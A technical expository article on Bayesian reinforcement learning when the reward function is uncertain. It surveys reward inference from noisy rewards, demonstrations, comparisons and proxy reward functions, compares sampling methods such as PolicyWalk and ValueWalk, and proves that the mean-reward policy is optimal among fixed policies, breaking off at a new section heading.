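# Bayesian reinforcement learning with an uncertain reward function, and the mean-reward policy as its approximation

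## Acting when the reward function is uncertain

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that choose a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as they can. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the reward function determines that number. In Bayesian reinforcement learning with an uncertain reward function, the agent does not know the reward function. It assigns a probability to each of a set of candidates, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and looks for the way of acting that does best on average over the candidates.

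An obvious shortcut is to average the candidate reward functions into one and solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem for that average. The resulting policy, called the mean-reward policy, takes little computation to find. It is optimal in some settings, but in others it collects much less reward than a better policy would.

### The decision problem

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

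- a set $S$ of states the world can be in;
- a set $A$ of actions;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by the factor $\gamma^t$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), uses an online shop as its running example. The state is what the retailer knows about a customer, including the contents of the shopping cart. The action is the next product to advertise, the transition probabilities describe how customers respond, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

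A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the simplest kind assigns one action to each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent collects along the way. Since the world is partly random, the same policy can bring different returns on different occasions, and the value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return from a given starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s,R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

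Most textbooks omit $R$ from the arguments of the value function because they consider only one reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) includes it, which is useful here because a policy's value depends on which candidate reward function is correct. The paper also uses "Markov decision process" for the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount alone, and "Markov decision *problem*" for the process together with its reward function. In these terms, the agent considered here knows the process but is uncertain about the reward function that completes the problem.

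When $R$ is known, an optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. The methods for finding one use the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

Now let there be several candidates $R_1, R_2, \dots$ One of them is the true reward function, the one that settles how well the agent has done, whether or not the agent ever sees it. The agent's belief $b$ gives a probability $b(R_i)$ to each. (With a continuum of candidates an integral replaces the sum below, and nothing else changes.) The agent's aim is to choose the policy that maximises

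$$J(\pi)=\sum_i b(R_i)\,V^{\pi}(s_0,R_i)$$

This formula contains two averages. The one inside $V$ is over the ways the world might unfold, and the outer one is over the agent's uncertainty about its reward function. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives the same double average for a system that makes decisions on a user's behalf, and Boutilier calls it "expected expected utility" in a paper from the following year.

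An agent can maximise its average return or, as in robust reinforcement learning, its return in the worst case. Lee, Hou and colleagues (2018) contrast the two approaches in *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty*, and object that a robust agent can become overly conservative when the worst case is extreme.

The mean reward function weights each candidate by its probability:

$$\bar R(s,a)=\sum_i b(R_i)\,R_i(s,a)$$

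A mean-reward policy is any policy that is optimal for $\bar R$, computed as if the belief will not change. In an MDP with a known reward function, an agent can act optimally by looking only at the current state. When the reward function is uncertain, the history can contain evidence about it, so a policy that uses the history may do better than every policy that ignores it. The formula for $J$ also applies to history-dependent policies, provided that $V^{\pi}(s_0,R_i)$ accounts for the evidence the agent would observe if $R_i$ were true. The policy that maximises $J$ when history-dependent policies are included is the Bayes-optimal policy. It is usually defined through the Bayes-adaptive MDP, a larger decision process whose state includes the belief.

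### Noisy rewards and hidden rewards

An agent can be unsure of its reward function for two rather different reasons.

The agent may observe its rewards with noise. Two customers in the same state who see the same advertisement will spend different amounts, so the profit from an advertisement is random. The retailer observes individual profits but does not know their average. Only the average matters for expected return, so the unknown reward function is the table of average rewards for each state and action. *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (Duff and Barto, 1996) describes about the smallest problem of this kind. A decision-maker has twenty flips to divide between two coins with unknown biases, and wants as many heads as possible. A good strategy mostly flips the coin that looks better so far, but occasionally flips the other in case its poor results were bad luck.

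There is relatively little research on this version of the problem. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that most Bayesian work that learns an explicit model of the world treats the reward function as known and only the transitions as uncertain. They explain that designers usually set the reward from knowledge of the domain, whereas the dynamics are often hard to write down in advance.

In the other case the agent never sees the true reward, because the reward function describes what some person wants, which can't be measured directly. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, use a medical example. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or no test, and later has to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one is more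 accurate and can be done earlier. Doctors know these probabilities fairly well, but they don't know how a particular patient weighs a miscarriage against the birth of a child with Down's syndrome. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best course depends heavily on that preference. Clinical practice had often used the same utility function (which assigns a number to each outcome, and here serves as the reward function) for everybody, and this led to the blanket recommendation to test all women over 35.

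Asking the patient for their whole utility function is impractical. More than 70 outcomes remain even after excluding the impossible and very rare ones, and people find the questions hard and answer them inconsistently. Chajewska and colleagues therefore treat the function as a random draw from a known distribution, which can be estimated from databases of earlier patients' answers, and narrow it down with a few well-chosen questions.

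An agent can learn about the reward function from a person's behaviour instead of their answers. Ramachandran and Amir's agent watches an expert and infers which reward functions would explain the expert's actions, and usually several would. In their toy example, an expert keeps steering towards one state, from which the next step leads back to that state or on to one of two others, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir argue for keeping a distribution over reward functions because a typical problem contains too little information to single out one.

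The same equations apply to noisy and hidden rewards. In both cases, the agent needs an observation model, which is an assumed probability of each piece of evidence given each candidate reward function. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs. For the shop, the observation model gives the chance of a \$40 sale if the average is \$25. For the patient, it gives the chance that she answers "yes" to a question given particular utilities. Boutilier's model includes fixed rates of mistaken yeses and mistaken noes for each type of question. Lee and colleagues put all unknowns, including rewards and dynamics, into one hidden variable. Their motivating cases include a home robot that has to work out what its user is trying to do and a car on roads whose condition changes from day to day.

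Noisy rewards and hidden rewards share the same mathematics but differ in two practical ways. First, when rewards are noisy, the agent learns by acting, since every flip of a coin gives it both a reward and information about that coin. When the reward is hidden, the agent can act for years and learn nothing about its goal unless a person reacts, answers a question or demonstrates what to do. Second, profits are in dollars whichever candidate is true, but utilities inferred from people have no common unit. Boutilier concedes in a footnote that averaging over such utilities makes sense only under certain "calibration assumptions", and he advises uneasy readers to think of expected money instead.

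### A running example

A very small example shows most of what can happen. An agent in a single state chooses once among three options, A, B and C, and considers two candidate reward functions equally likely. Because there is only one choice, the return is the reward of the chosen option.

| Option | Reward under $R_1$ | Reward under $R_2$ | Mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | −8 | 1 |
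| B | −8 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean reward for A is ½ · 10 + ½ · (−8) = 1, and by symmetry B has the same mean. The mean-reward policy therefore takes C.

A is the best option under $R_1$ and B is the best under $R_2$, so an agent that takes C is certain to miss the best option. It takes C anyway because a wrong guess between A and B loses so much reward. An agent that acted only on the likelier candidate would do worse. If the probability of $R_1$ rose to 0.55, for example, that agent would take A, with an expected reward of 0.55 · 10 − 0.45 · 8 = 1.9, while C would still give 3.

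In general, if $p$ is the probability of $R_1$, option A has mean reward $18p-8$, which exceeds C's reward of 3 when $p$ is above 11/18, or about 0.61. The agent chooses B when $p$ is below 7/18, or about 0.39, and C when $p$ is between these two values. The evidence therefore doesn't have to be overwhelming to change the agent's choice.

Suppose the agent in this example can choose many times. If it sees its rewards and they come without noise, a single try of A tells it which reward function is true, since a 10 means $R_1$ and a −8 means $R_2$. If the reward is hidden, its belief stays at one half even after a thousand tries of A.

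### Where the problem comes from

The older of the two lines of work is adaptive control, the engineering of controllers that learn about a system while they run it. Duff and Barto trace the Bayesian solution to Bellman and Kalaba (1959), who added a summary of everything the controller had observed to the system's state, then applied dynamic programming to this enlarged state. Feldbaum's 1961 theory of dual control addressed the same tension between controlling a system and learning about it. J. J. Martin's 1967 book, *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*, treated the Markov case. The name "Bayes-adaptive" is associated with Duff's 2002 dissertation, *Optimal learning*, which is about procedures for computing such solutions.

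Bayesian reinforcement learning research has mostly focused on unknown dynamics. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) puts a prior over transition probabilities and takes the reward function as given. The general overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still presents the model this way.

The other line of work started from people's preferences. Decision analysts had long estimated utility functions by asking people to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. Chajewska and colleagues treated the utility function as random and inferred it from such choices. Boutilier then treated choosing the questions as a sequential decision problem. Inverse reinforcement learning developed separately. In 1998, Russell posed the problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour, its sensory inputs and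 a model of its environment. Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for MDPs in 2000, which returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir instead inferred a probability distribution over reward functions.

The two lines of work reach rather different conclusions about replacing an uncertain quantity with its mean. In control, Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller suggested in 1965 replacing the unknown transition probabilities with their means, solving the resulting problem, taking one step, updating and repeating. They offered this as a heuristic and warned that it might never try a policy that looked bad at first but was in fact very good. In work on preferences, Chajewska and colleagues call it "well-known" that the best strategy under an uncertain utility function is the one that is best for its mean, and Ramachandran and Amir prove the matching theorem for MDPs.

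The theorem and the warning are both correct, because the theorem covers averaging rewards under a fixed belief, while the warning covers an agent that keeps learning, in that case about transitions as well. The remaining questions are when acting on the mean reward function is exactly right and how much reward it loses otherwise. In the running example, an agent that must choose now, without learning more, can do no better than C, which gives a reward of 3. If it could first be told which of $R_1$ and $R_2$ is true, it would get 10 either way.

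## How evidence changes the distribution over reward functions

An agent revises its belief over candidate reward functions by Bayes' rule. When it observes a piece of evidence $e$, the new probability of candidate $R_i$ is

$$b'(R_i)=\frac{P(e\mid R_i)\,b(R_i)}{\sum_j P(e\mid R_j)\,b(R_j)}$$

The observation model gives $P(e\mid R_i)$, and the denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The new belief $b'$, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

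With two candidates, odds are easier to work with. The agent multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, $P(e\mid R_1)/P(e\mid R_2)$. In the running example, the candidates start at even odds, and the agent switches from C to A when the probability of $R_1$ passes 11/18, or odds of 11 to 7. So any observation more than about 1.57 times as probable under $R_1$ as under $R_2$ makes the agent switch.

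With a continuum of candidates, the prior is a density over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing it to suit the kind of task. A uniform density over a bounded range expresses complete ignorance. A normal or Laplace density centred on zero suits problems in which most states have rewards near zero. For planning problems with a few goals and many worthless states, they propose a Beta density with one peak at each end of the range. For adventure games, where an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon, they use the Ising model from physics, which lets the rewards of neighbouring states depend on one another. The choice matters most where the prior density is zero, because it stays zero there whatever the agent observes.

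### Noisy rewards

An agent that sees its own rewards through noise has the simplest update. Take the online shop, and let the retailer's belief about the average profit from one advertisement be a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Each sale equals the true average plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After a sale of $r$, the belief is again normal, with

$$m'=m+\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\,(r-m),\qquad \frac{1}{v'}=\frac{1}{v}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

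Suppose the retailer expects an average of \$25 with a standard deviation of \$10, and individual sales vary around the average with a standard deviation of \$20. One customer spends \$40. The fraction in the formula is 100/(100 + 400) = 1/5, so the mean moves a fifth of the way from \$25 to \$40, to \$28. The variance falls from 100 to 80, so the standard deviation falls to about \$8.90. Four sales averaging \$40 would bring the mean to \$32.50 and the standard deviation to about \$7.10.

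The new variance doesn't depend on $r$. The retailer would be just as confident after a sale of \$400 as after a sale of \$26, although the \$400 sale ought to raise doubts about the model. This matters again below, when two sources of evidence disagree.

### Demonstrations

When the reward is hidden, the agent may be able to watch someone who knows it. Let $Q^*(s,a,R)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally for $R$. In the usual observation model, the probability that the expert takes an action rises exponentially with this value:

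$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. At $\alpha=0$ the expert chooses at random, and when $\alpha$ is large the expert almost always picks the best action. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward, not exploring, and that the expert's policy doesn't change over time. The probability of a whole demonstration is then the product of the probabilities of its actions.

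In the running example $Q^*$ is just the reward. Suppose the expert picks A, which is worth 10 under $R_1$ and −8 under $R_2$. The denominators are equal by symmetry, and the likelihood ratio is $e^{18\alpha}$. How much the agent learns from this one choice depends almost entirely on $\alpha$:

| Assumed $\alpha$ | Odds for $R_1$ after the expert picks A | Probability of $R_1$ | Agent's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
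| 0.02 | 1.43 to 1 | 0.59 | C |
| 0.1 | 6.05 to 1 | 0.86 | A |
| 1 | about 66 million to 1 | above 0.9999999 | A |

The formula that Ramachandran and Amir actually use for the posterior differs from the one above in a way that is easy to miss. They write it as

$$P(R\mid \text{demonstration})\propto e^{\alpha\sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)}\,P(R)$$

and treat everything else as a constant. But the denominator of the action probabilities depends on $R$. Without it, the formula favours reward functions that are generous everywhere. Adding 1 to the reward of every state changes no optimal policy, yet it raises every $Q^*$ by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and so raises this likelihood. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call the 2007 likelihood ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. They use the normalised version, as most later work does.

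Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and the agent knows all of it, Ng and Russell's older, non-Bayesian algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. They argue that this function is a poor summary of the posterior, because the posterior typically has several separate peaks. They prefer the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error.

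### Comparisons between trajectories

A person who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to say which of two attempts was better. A trajectory $\tau$ is one such attempt, a sequence of states, and $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along it. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

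$$P(\tau_j\text{ preferred to }\tau_i\mid R)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures confidence in the person's answers, much as $\alpha$ measures confidence in the expert's actions. If a user in the running example says they prefer A to C, and $\beta$ is 0.1, that answer has probability 0.67 under $R_1$ and 0.25 under $R_2$, which raises the probability of $R_1$ to 0.73. A demonstration of A with $\alpha=0.1$ raises it further, to 0.86, because the expert has chosen A over B as well as C.

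The comparison formula is easier to compute than the demonstration formula because it contains no $Q^*$. To find the probability of an answer, the agent adds up rewards along two trajectories it already has, without having to work out the best behaviour.

### A written reward function as evidence

Often a designer writes down a reward function, but designers leave things out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written function as a proxy, meaning an observation about what the designer wants, instead of taking it literally. In the paper's example, Alice designs a robot that must reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt paths and doesn't mention lava, which the robot then encounters.

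Their observation model rests on the assumption that a designer tends to write a proxy that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$ of features such as the number of steps on grass. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the weights Alice wrote, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. A robot that optimises the proxy in $\tilde M$ follows trajectory $\xi$ with probability $\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)$. Then

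$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\right]\right)$$

The expectation is the true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and $\beta$ expresses how good Alice is at designing reward functions. Write $\tilde\phi$ for the average features of that behaviour. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi')\,d\tilde w'$$

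where the integral runs over all the proxies $\tilde w'$ that Alice might have written, each with its own average features $\tilde\phi'$.

No trajectory in the training environment touches lava, so the lava feature is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and in every $\tilde\phi'$, and the weight on lava drops out of the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. The agent rightly stays as unsure about lava as it was before Alice wrote her function, whereas a literal reading of the function gives lava a weight of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the posterior with a cautious planning method, so the robot avoids the lava.

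### Why the posterior is expensive

The update takes one line of arithmetic when there are two candidate reward functions and one choice. But in an environment with $N$ states, a reward function is a point in $N$-dimensional space, and the posterior for demonstrations and proxies has no closed form, so an agent has to approximate it. Each candidate it considers takes a lot of computation, because the likelihood of a demonstration depends on $Q^*$, which the agent can only get from a reward function by solving the whole planning problem.

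The denominator in Bayes' rule is an integral over all reward functions, but it is the same for every candidate, so a method that only compares candidates can ignore it. The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ in inverse reward design doesn't cancel, because it changes with $w$. To evaluate it, the agent has to solve a planning problem for every proxy that the designer could have written. Statisticians call a likelihood of this kind doubly intractable.

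Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The first replaces the integral with a sum over a finite sample of proxies. The second integrates over trajectories and raises the result to the power $\beta$, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning from $\beta$ imaginary demonstrations, all with the average features $\tilde\phi$. An agent that assumes its designer is highly skilled (a large $\beta$) therefore behaves as if it had watched her many times, though it has only one written reward function.

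### PolicyWalk

The usual way to approximate such a posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, spending time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The average of the reward functions it visits estimates the mean reward function.

Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward vectors:

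1. Pick a random reward vector $R$ on the grid and compute its optimal policy $\pi$.
2. Pick a neighbouring vector $\tilde R$ at random.
3. Compute the value of every action under $\tilde R$, assuming that the agent follows the old policy $\pi$ afterwards.
4. If some action now beats the one $\pi$ prescribes, then $\pi$ is no longer optimal. Improve it, starting from $\pi$, until it is optimal for $\tilde R$.
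5. If $\tilde R$ has a higher posterior density than $R$, move there. If not, move there with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities, and otherwise stay at $R$.
6. Go back to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 save computation. For a fixed policy, the value of an action is a linear function of the rewards, so step 3 is quick. Neighbouring reward vectors usually have the same optimal policy or nearly the same one, so step 4 takes few policy improvements, if any.

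Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the walk gets within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to $N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $N$ is the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink like $1/N$. They consider this harmless because multiplying the rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. But the likelihood depends on $\alpha$ times the values, so shrinking the rewards without changing $\alpha$ also weakens the evidence from each action. Raising $\alpha$ to compensate makes the bound grow exponentially, so the theorem guarantees fast sampling only when the evidence is weak.

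On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. The method did less well in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's trials. There it made small but consistent improvements on whatever reward function it started from, and its results depended more on that starting function than on anything else.

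### Cheaper methods

One way to reduce the computation is to use evidence whose likelihood can be calculated without planning, such as the ranked trajectories that Brown and colleagues use in Bayesian REX. They train a neural network to summarise each game screen in 64 numbers, then freeze it and model the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, so only the weights remain uncertain. The computer adds up these numbers once for each trajectory, and can then score a candidate set of weights with a few multiplications.

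Drawing 100,000 samples from the posterior took about five minutes on a laptop, given 66 comparisons between Atari game recordings. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample, because it would have to train a game-playing agent for each candidate reward function. However, the faster method's posterior covers only reward functions that the 64 features can express, so it understates the uncertainty if the features miss something important. In small gridworlds (mazes of square cells) with more than five optimal demonstrations, the standard method did significantly better.

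Brown and colleagues also trained agents on two summaries of the posterior, its mean and its most probable reward function. Agents trained on the mean had higher average scores in three of five games, most clearly in the racing game Enduro, by 488 to 135. Agents trained on the most probable function scored slightly higher in Beam Rider and Breakout.

A test in Breakout shows how much a posterior mean can change with very little evidence. The player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, so a policy that never releases the ball scores nothing. The first posterior gave this idle policy an average predicted return of 41.2, but gave only 13.9 to a partly trained agent that actually scored about 41 points. Brown and colleagues then added two recordings: one of the idle policy, ranked below all the original demonstrations, and one of a strong policy, ranked above them. The idle policy's predicted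 return fell to −5.0, and the partly trained agent's rose to 26.3.

Comparisons aren't always available. Hospital records, for instance, contain what doctors did but no rankings. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed their method AVRIL for such cases. AVRIL replaces the random walk with variational inference, in which one picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. One neural network outputs a normal distribution $q_\phi$ for the reward of each state and action, and another, $Q_\theta$, estimates the values of actions. A computer trains both together to maximise the sum, over the recorded steps, of

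$$\log\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi\,\|\,p\big)+\lambda\log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma Q_\theta(s',a'')\big)$$

where $s'$ and $a''$ are the next state and action in the record. The first term is the demonstration likelihood from before. The next one is a penalty that grows as $q_\phi$ moves away from the prior $p$. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, ties the two networks together. If $Q_\theta$ gives the values of actions, then the Bellman equation fixes what the rewards must have been, and those rewards should be probable under $q_\phi$. There is no planning problem inside the loop.

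Chan and van der Schaar used intensive-care records to test how often each method predicted doctors' decisions about ventilation and antibiotics. AVRIL correctly predicted 75.4% of the decisions, compared with 71.6% for the best rival method. This is evidence that AVRIL imitates doctors well, but a method can predict actions accurately and still misestimate the uncertainty about the reward.

That is what Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found when they compared AVRIL with a slower method in 2024. Their own method, ValueWalk, goes back to MCMC but walks through the space of values instead of rewards. To get from rewards to values one has to solve a planning problem. The opposite direction takes one line:

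$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Each step of the sampler proposes a table of values and computes the rewards from it. It then calculates the prior probability of the rewards, correcting for the change of variables, and the likelihood of the demonstrations given the values. Replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation gives the calculation a gradient, which makes it possible to use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the gradient to take long steps while avoiding improbable regions.

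Successive points in a random walk resemble each other, so the fair measure of speed is the time per effective sample, meaning the time it takes to gain as much information as one independent draw. Bajgar and colleagues measured it, in seconds, on three gridworlds:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
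| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. The better sampler accounts for a factor of about 13, and the switch from rewards to values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. Tests on the smallest grid found no significant difference between the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk.

AVRIL's posterior on that grid was much too narrow for some states, and it made the true rewards of both the goal (10) and the obstacle (−30) extremely unlikely. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to the value network, which holds a single estimate of each value and so passes no uncertainty on to the rewards. The MCMC posterior for the goal was wide because an expert who heads for a corner where the episode ends may be seeking a reward there or just avoiding worse states. Still, AVRIL takes one to five minutes on standard control tasks where ValueWalk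 takes between two and 19 hours, so it may be the only practical option for large problems.

All these methods need a formula for the likelihood. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS*, by Masini, Viscardi and Baccini (2026), uses simulation instead. The agent draws possible parameters, simulates a history under each, and keeps the parameters whose simulated histories resemble the real one. The reward function is given, and the agent learns the dynamics. Applying this method to demonstrations would require simulating an expert for each candidate reward function, which generally means solving the planning problem again.

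### When the observation model is wrong

Faster computation doesn't help if the observation model is false, and Bayes' rule doesn't detect this. Suppose the agent in the running example assumes $\alpha=1$ and sees the expert pick C. This choice has a probability of about 0.0009 under both $R_1$ and $R_2$, which is a reason to doubt the model. But because the two probabilities are the same, their ratio is 1 and the belief stays at one half.

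A more common worry is that the agent assumes a person to be more rational than she is. Suppose $R_1$ is true and the person chooses almost at random because her true $\alpha$ is 0.02. She picks A 39% of the time, B 27% and C 34%. An agent that assumes $\alpha=1$ watches her choose once. If she picks B, it concludes at odds of 66 million to one that $R_2$ is true, takes B itself and gets −8. Averaged over her possible choices, this agent gets about 2.7. An agent with the right $\alpha$ would stay with C whatever she picked and get 3, so the agent that overrates her would have done better not to watch. Because it is falsely certain, it also has no reason to ask her a question or wait for more evidence.

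One remedy is to treat $\alpha$ as unknown too. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a prior on it and infer it together with the reward function. If the agent gives $\alpha=0.02$ and $\alpha=1$ equal probability, a single choice of A moves the odds to about 5 to 1 instead of 66 million to 1. The agent then learns about the person's $\alpha$ as well as her goals from further choices, since somebody who picks A, then B, then C is very unlikely to have an $\alpha$ of 1.

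This works for random mistakes, which average out over many choices, but not for mistakes that all go the same way. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) imagine a woman, also called Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say it only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. In the second case, an agent that treats every choice as a noisy attempt to get what she wants will, each time she eats cake, become more confident that she prefers it, which is wrong.

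When a person's words and actions conflict, an agent that learns from both will have two confident and incompatible conclusions. The standard approach multiplies the likelihoods. If each source is confident, every reward function is very improbable given at least one of them, so the product is tiny everywhere, and normalising it magnifies whichever values are least tiny.

Suppose that two sources give Gaussian estimates of the weight on some feature, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the prior is flat. The posterior has mean 5 and variance ½. Both estimates are about seven posterior standard deviations from 5, so the agent is nearly certain that both sources are wrong and that the true weight is near 5, a value neither source supports. The variance would also be ½ if the sources had agreed, so their disagreement does not make the agent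 any less confident.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues think that the agent should instead retreat to a broader distribution, since at least one source must rest on a bad model and nobody knows which. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design or MIRD, starts from two reward functions, one inferred from each source. To draw one sample, it

1. picks a random fraction $f$ between 0 and 1;
2. simulates a set of trajectories, of which a fraction $f$ come from an agent that optimises one reward function and the rest from an agent that optimises the other;
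3. finds a single reward function that explains the whole set, by inverse reinforcement learning.

Repeating this many times gives a distribution over reward functions. Optimising any one of them produces behaviour whose average features are a weighted average of those that the two original functions produce, so the behaviours range from what one source recommends to what the other recommends. When the reward is linear in the features, the return is too, so the true return of each behaviour lies between the true returns of the original two. An agent that optimises any reward function from the distribution therefore does no worse than if it had followed the worse of the two sources.

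MIRD is designed to avoid multiplying likelihoods, but it has its own limitations. If both sources lead to the same bad behaviour, so does every reward function in the distribution. The distribution can also exclude the true reward function when that function takes some weights from one source and some from the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show this in a small kitchen environment. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it can't undo any of these steps. One source gives weight 3 to cake and none to toast, the other does the reverse, and both give 1 to pasta.

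If one trusts that at least one source leads to the right behaviour, the agent should make dough, as MIRD does, since no source's reward function favours pasta. But if each source may have overrated its own favourite, the true weights could be 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta, and the agent should leave the flour unused. MIRD-IF, a variant that mixes the sources feature by feature, does leave it unused. No method can satisfy both demands, so the designer has to decide how the sources are likely to be wrong. These tests used one toy environment with known dynamics, and the guarantee on returns covers acting on any one reward function in MIRD's distribution, not on the distribution's mean.

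## Why the best fixed policy is the one for the mean reward

Suppose the agent has finished gathering evidence and must act on its current belief. It wants the policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$, averaged over a possibly very large number of candidate reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it can find this policy by averaging the candidates into the mean reward function $\bar R$ and solving one ordinary planning problem, without evaluating policies under each candidate separately.

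### The proof

Take any fixed policy $\pi$. Let $R_\pi$ be the vector of rewards that it earns, with entry $R(s,\pi(s))$ for state $s$, and let $T^\pi$ be the matrix of its transition probabilities. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy has no maximum in it:

$$V^\pi(R)=R_\pi+\gamma T^\pi V^\pi(R)$$

Solving for the values gives

$$V^\pi(R)=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R_\pi=R_\pi+\gamma T^\pi R_\pi+\gamma^2(T^\pi)^2R_\pi+\dots$$

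Row $s$ of the inverse matrix has a simple meaning. Its entry for state $s'$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ when the agent starts in $s$, with a visit $t$ steps from now counting as $\gamma^t$ of a visit. Call this number $d^\pi_s(s')$. Then

$$V^\pi(s,R)=\sum_{s'}d^\pi_s(s')\,R(s',\pi(s'))$$

For example, with $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that alternates between two states makes 5.26 discounted visits to the first and 4.74 to the second, so its value is 5.26 times the first reward plus 4.74 times the second. The visit counts depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the rewards. The value of a fixed policy is therefore a linear function of the reward vector, and the expectation over reward functions passes inside the sum:

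$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^\pi(s,R)\big]=\sum_{s'}d^\pi_s(s')\,\bar R(s',\pi(s'))=V^\pi(s,\bar R)$$

With $s=s_0$, the left side is $J(\pi)$, and the right side is the value of $\pi$ in an ordinary MDP with reward function $\bar R$. The same policy therefore maximises both. An optimal policy for a known reward function has the highest value from every state, so the mean-reward policy has the highest expected return whatever state the agent starts in.

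The argument holds only if the policy stays the same while $R$ varies. The value of the best policy for $R$ is a maximum of linear functions of $R$, one for each policy, and such a maximum is generally not linear. In the running example, the best option under each candidate reward is worth 10, so the best values average 10, but the best option for the average reward is worth only 3.

### Policies that use the history

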